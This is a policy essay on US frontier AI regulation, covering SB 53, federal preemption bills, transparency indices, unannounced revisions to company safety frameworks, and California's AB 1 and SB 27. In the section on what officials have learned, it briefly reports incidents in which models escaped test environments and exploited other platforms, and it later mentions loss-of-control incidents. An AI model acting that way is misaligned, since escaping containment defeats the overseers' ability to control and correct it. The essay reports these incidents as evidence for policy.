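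Congress can override a state law even if the law survives every court challenge. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. This is called preemption. The California Legislature notes that SB 53 similarly prevents the state's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

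#### The December 2025 executive order

In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. His December executive order called for a minimally burdensome national policy, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

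The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because a president cannot preempt state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. An agency can sometimes preempt state law if Congress has given it the power, but Congress has not clearly given any agency this power over frontier AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC goes further and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, which is a little too broad as a general rule.

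The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. It could argue that California is regulating business in other states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the farms were in other states. SB 53 does not favor California companies over others, so it looks fairly secure on this point.

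#### The Great American AI Act

Congress has already rejected a much cruder form of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove it from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A moratorium pauses state authority without necessarily replacing it with a federal standard, as the Center for American Progress (2025) explains.

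Representatives Obernolte and Trahan instead proposed a bargain in their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released on June 4, 2026. The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, large frontier developers would have had to write and follow risk plans and report critical safety incidents to the federal testing office, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). States would have kept their power to regulate how people use AI.

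The bar would have covered more than catastrophic risk. It would have displaced AB 2013, according to a document from Trahan's office described in Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). The bar's effect on SB 53 was less clear. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that California's and Illinois's frontier laws would survive, but other accounts disagreed.

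In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would preempt so many state laws.

#### The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause

The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced seven weeks later, has a narrower clause with no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own agencies.

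In exchange, the bill would strengthen several of the duties it takes over from the states. It would require large developers to hire an auditor every year, as Illinois does. Developers would also have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control, even if nobody got hurt. A federal official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and to sue under the federal law, but their cases would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

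The clause has several weaknesses:

- **It leaves smaller developers to nobody.** The bill's duties start at 10^26 operations, but the clause protects any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model. If the invented company Cedar released a dangerous model trained with half that compute, the bill would not cover Cedar, and no state could make it publish a safety plan.
- **It could start too early.** The bill gives large developers a year to publish their frameworks but sets no later date for the clause to take effect. States might lose the power to enforce their framework rules as soon as the president signed, up to a year before the federal ones applied.
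- **The word "new" is ambiguous.** California could argue that SB 53's obligations are old ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but a judge might give more weight to the text than to a sponsor's summary.
- **The federal ban on lying is weaker.** It would cover only knowingly false statements in a model's transparency report. SB 53 also covers statements made elsewhere.

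Congress could easily fix the first two problems by limiting the clause to developers that have duties under the Act and delaying it until those duties begin.

Congress would displace the statute that California wrote for frontier developers, but some state rules would probably survive. California could probably keep its whistleblower protections, because the clause does not mention retaliation against employees. It could probably also still bring its case against OpenAI, because the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law are general laws.

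The bill went to House committees on the day of its introduction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Jung argues that any preemption bill will need support from both parties. Some prominent Republicans oppose preemption, including Governors Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

#### One national rule or many state ones

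The bill's sponsors argue that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so it cannot easily follow one safety plan in California and another in Texas. The strictest large state may set policy for people who cannot vote there. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that no state can match.

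The patchwork argument for federal override is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general because the three state laws are so similar. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that they have already effectively created a national compliance standard. A single rule would save companies more in areas where state laws really differ, such as hiring software and chatbots for children, but the FRONTIER Act leaves most of those laws in place.

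Supporters of state laws often describe the states as laboratories that can test different policies. States can supply ideas for later legislation, but it would be hard to measure which state's law makes people safer, because developers will probably apply the same safety practices everywhere. The FRONTIER Act copies much of its audit section from Illinois, including the requirement that auditors have "demonstrated competence", and has the same 72-hour deadline for incident reports. If Congress had barred new state laws in 2025, its members would have had no Illinois statute to copy.

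Congress could instead set a minimum and let states go further. The Center for American Progress points to the Clean Air Act, which generally allows states to adopt stronger protections. But the Act is stricter about products sold nationwide. Only California can set its own emission standards for new cars, and it needs federal permission. Other states may adopt California's standards but not write their own. A similar rule for AI would limit the number of different standards without ending state experiments. But federal politicians could withdraw permission, as Congress and President Trump did with some of California's permissions in 2025.

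OpenAI has promoted another route, which it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that form a national standard Congress could later adopt. This helps to explain why OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, as Anthropic did. According to the Daily Herald, that bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against. The approach produces rules without waiting for Congress, but it works only while the states keep agreeing. It also gives companies a reason to oppose stricter state bills, such as New York's bill to set minimum safety standards, on the ground that they would make state laws inconsistent.

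## Judging whether transparency is enough

Even if Congress or the remaining states copied SB 53 word for word, the resulting laws might do too little. A minimal law is worth having if it gives officials information they use, changes how companies behave, and has benefits that justify its cost. There is little evidence on any of the three, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect.

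### What officials have learned

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policies. When Newsom's administration proposed much stricter rules in November 2026, it cited as evidence dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in other platforms, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

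Little of this evidence seems to have come from the law's reporting duty. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met the reporting threshold, and much of what the public knows comes from companies' voluntary accounts. Bauer-Kahan has a reason to stress the duty's failure because she is promoting a bill to widen it, but the state's emergency office reached the same conclusion about the Hugging Face attack.

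The confidential summaries on internal use may have been more useful. The emergency office receives them, and the agency that wrote the November recommendations consulted that office, but outsiders cannot tell whether the summaries influenced anything. The office will publish its first anonymized summary of incident reports in 2027, but that summary will contain little if few events qualify.

### Two indices of company behavior

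*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing and other resources used to build a company's flagship model, and the rest concern the model itself and how people use it. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports. For the six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI, they collected public information with some help from AI agents.

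The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell 29 points in a year, OpenAI's 14, Google's 6 and Anthropic's 5.

These figures probably exaggerate the decline, because the researchers substantially changed the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as xAI. Companies that stopped disclosing something are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

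The index came out in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline but doesn't measure the law's effect. Even perfect compliance might not raise the scores much, because SB 53 requires little or nothing on the subjects about which Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive: training data, training compute, and how people use their models and with what effect. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than others, but they chose to sign, so the code may not be the cause.

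The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader and more subjective. Seven independent experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition, and Anthropic came first in five of the six areas they examined (Krishan, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026). Its overall grade was still only a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F (TIC's en la Web, *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+*, 2026).

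The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and the grades reflect matters outside SB 53, such as Anthropic's military work, which the panel criticized. An F is therefore not evidence of a violation. But xAI says it complies with SB 53, so a company can apparently comply with a disclosure law, at least in its own view, while experts consider its safety practices a failure.

### Changes that companies did not announce

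The closest thing to a study of compliance with SB 53 is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which examines how companies revise their safety frameworks. Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions, and checked whether a reader could tell from each company's own account of a revision what had changed.

Eight of the revisions came with an account. They contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to something like a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. The account left out 118 of these entirely. For another 134, it mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction:

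**share not properly announced = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 ≈ 64%**

The share is 30% if we count only the changes that companies left out entirely. Companies failed to announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks did not necessarily get weaker overall. Together, the new and strengthened commitments slightly outnumber the other changes. But this count treats every commitment as equal, and abandoning one promise to stop training could matter more than adding dozens of promises about paperwork.

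Zhu relied heavily on Claude models to code the changes, and no other person coded them independently. The models often disagreed about whether an account had announced a change fully or only vaguely, so the 64% figure is less certain than the 30% one.

SB 53 does not seem to have made companies more open about revisions. Companies did not properly announce 60% of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend, and some of the documents were voluntary policies that the law may not cover.

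Two cases bear more directly on the law:

- **xAI** made 44 material changes when it replaced its December 2025 framework in June 2026, and 24 of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu found no account of the revision at all. xAI may therefore have broken SB 53's rule on justifying material changes, unless it published a justification that he missed.
- **Anthropic** keeps an itemized list of changes to its SB 53 compliance framework, which goes further than the law requires. But it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list against them.

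Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would show every edit, and Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its voluntary policy. Amending SB 53 this way would impose little burden and would not require the state to decide how safe a model has to be.

### Have the leading developers retreated?

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the stronger accusation that the three leading developers have all abandoned or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. The paper does not list the cases, but the record partly supports the claim for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

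#### Anthropic

By Zhu's count, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26 when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.0. It explained at length why it had loosened promises that bound only itself, arguing mainly that the world might be less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

That is a serious argument, but Anthropic also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention this in the account. If companies cannot keep burdensome promises while their rivals make none, that is a reason for a law that binds all of them.

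#### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework weakened, removed or relocated 30 commitments and strengthened 2. It reduced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to an option to use outside evaluators. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the decision publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

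In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required for the model, which the company treated as highly capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. A company that writes its own standard can also argue about what the standard means, and vague wording makes that easier.

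#### Google

Google DeepMind once had a threshold for models that substantially sped up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. It later removed the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Its next revision, however, strengthened 10 commitments and weakened 6.

Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a model card, and explained that the early release was experimental. A company could try the same explanation under SB 53, because the duty to publish a report does not cover releases made mainly for development or evaluation.

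ARI is right that all three companies loosened or reinterpreted commitments, though they also added some and had reasons for several of the changes. SB 53 would have required them to publish a justification for any material change to a covered framework, but it would not have prevented the changes.

### What compliance costs

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) leaves for future work the question of how much time and staff disclosure would require. It suggests that companies could reduce the work by publishing redacted versions of the confidential summaries they already have to write.

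If a developer needed 20 extra people to comply with SB 53, at $500,000 each, it would spend $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. A company that already writes model cards and safety frameworks would probably need fewer than 20.

The less visible costs could matter more. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that large developers will file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, and that officials will not use them. Safety staff who spend a week on such a filing lose that week for testing models. Still, these hidden costs would have to be very high to make SB 53 expensive for a frontier developer, and the better objection to the law is that it accomplishes too little.

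### Should the law stay narrow?

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defends SB 53 because the law leaves companies room to experiment and lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks. Experts do not yet agree on what counts as dangerous behavior in a model, so a detailed standard might well be wrong. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute has also called transparency the right starting point.

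Reason Foundation also sees problems. It estimates that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take an eighth as many four years later:

**10^26 ÷ 2^(48 ÷ 16) = 1.25 × 10^25**

The law would then miss models as capable as those it covers today. Reason Foundation adds that if the reports become routine paperwork, legislators may turn to heavier regulation. Legislators have already begun to do so, mainly because of the incidents of 2026.

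Others, including trade groups that fought SB 53, oppose even these duties. One argument for their position is that general law already applies to AI companies, as California's case against OpenAI shows. But that case came four months after the Hugging Face attack and depends partly on what OpenAI chose to disclose. General law is more useful for punishing a company after an accident than for making sure the state is warned of one.

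ARI thinks SB 53 lacks verification, minimum standards, a way to update the rules, and emergency powers. If a company identified a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use, the statute itself would not require the company to reduce that risk. After signing the law, Newsom said it "does a little, not enough".

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal alternative for developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would assess whether each developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers might eventually help check compliance, but only the government could judge whether the framework is good enough. Developers would also report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated their own research.

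Judging whether a framework is good enough is harder. ARI would let the government tighten the standards over time but never lower the margin of safety. That would prevent the kind of retreat ARI accuses companies of. It could also lock in an early mistake, although regulators could relax a technical rule if the margin of safety stayed the same. The government would need examiners who understand frontier models, and it would compete with the developers to hire them.

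### Power over development itself

By November 2026, two prominent supporters of SB 53 were asking for much more than disclosure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

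The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. If each model quickly helps to build a better one, a yearly audit or a quarterly report could arrive several model generations late. The wait would slow Anthropic's rivals, but it would also apply to Anthropic, so the proposal is not simply self-serving.

On November 18, Newsom's administration released recommendations that went at least as far. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

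This is a big change from 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which also had a shutdown requirement. Newsom has little time left to act on the recommendations, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### California's AB 1 and SB 27

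On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that would put much of this into law. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsor both, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

| | SB 53 | AB 1 | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Trigger for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development | More than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development |
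| Who checks | Nobody in particular | Evaluators whom the state assigns to large developers | Independent verifiers, from October 2028 |
| New state power | None over training or release | Emergency orders, including suspending a model's training, use or release | Limits on computing for research and on using new models for it |

#### AB 1

AB 1, by Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53 as the ASSURE Act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill and sums it up as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill would count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risks before using it internally and before releasing it.

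The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Companies would have 24 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

Replacing revenue with spending would fix an odd gap in SB 53. Birch, the invented lab that spends $2 billion a year and sells nothing, would become a large developer. Cedar, whose open-weight model took 5 × 10^25 operations, would come under the law for the first time. But more companies would have duties as training gets cheaper, and the state would have to find enough qualified evaluators.

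#### SB 27

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would deliberately slow down the largest developers. It would cap the share of their computing power they can use for frontier research and development, and make them wait after finishing a model before using it to automate that work. During that wait, they could still sell the model, test it and use it for safety and security. The bill leaves both the cap and the length of the delay blank.

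A company can meet a cap on the *share* of its computing used for research without doing less research. Suppose it uses 60 units of computing for research and 40 for everything else, and the state sets the cap at 50%. The company could cut its research to 40 units, or it could rent 20 more units to serve customers and leave its research unchanged.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) identify a larger loophole in *Analyzing SB 27*, though they support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. The cap and the delay cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could train a smaller model and use it for research immediately. Because training methods are improving so fast, they argue, this new model might be better than the older, larger ones the company would be allowed to use.

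Enforcement would also lag, because the limits would start on April 1, 2027, but nobody independent would have to verify the companies' figures until 18 months later. Even the starting date is ambitious, since a California law normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house votes to make it urgent. According to Newsweek, the draft Great American AI Act could also override some of the bill's requirements if Congress passed it.

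AB 1 builds on SB 53, and most of its additions respond to observed failures. SB 27 responds mainly to a forecast. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, waiting for better evidence could be disastrous, but if they are wrong, the bill would slow useful research for little benefit. Disclosure can help legislators judge whether the forecast is right, which is a good reason to require SB 27's monthly reports on computing even if they reject the bill's limits.

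### Licensing without a licensing law

While states regulated disclosure, the federal government controlled model releases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over hacking concerns. Both models returned on July 1. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, then released it publicly on July 9, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*.

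An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the executive order behind the government's testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement. A formal licensing system would at least have published criteria and an appeals process. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. The public cannot read the government's reasons for holding back a model, although it can read a company's reasons for releasing one.

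Weak statutes may lead to this kind of control. Officials who believe a model is dangerous will look for a way to stop it, and no American law on frontier AI provides one. They therefore turn to laws written for other purposes, or to requests that a company would find hard to refuse. A company may prefer a stricter law with clear rules to a lighter one that leaves it dependent on officials' goodwill.

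The events of June are only modest evidence for this theory. Congress had passed no frontier AI statute, and a tougher California law would not have taken export controls away from the Commerce Department. An administration might also use informal pressure even when it has formal powers, because informal pressure is faster and harder to challenge in court.

A federal law could limit the practice only if it specified when the government may stop a model and barred it from using other methods. ARI's plan does the first. An emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend the withdrawal of Anthropic's models before a judge within days.
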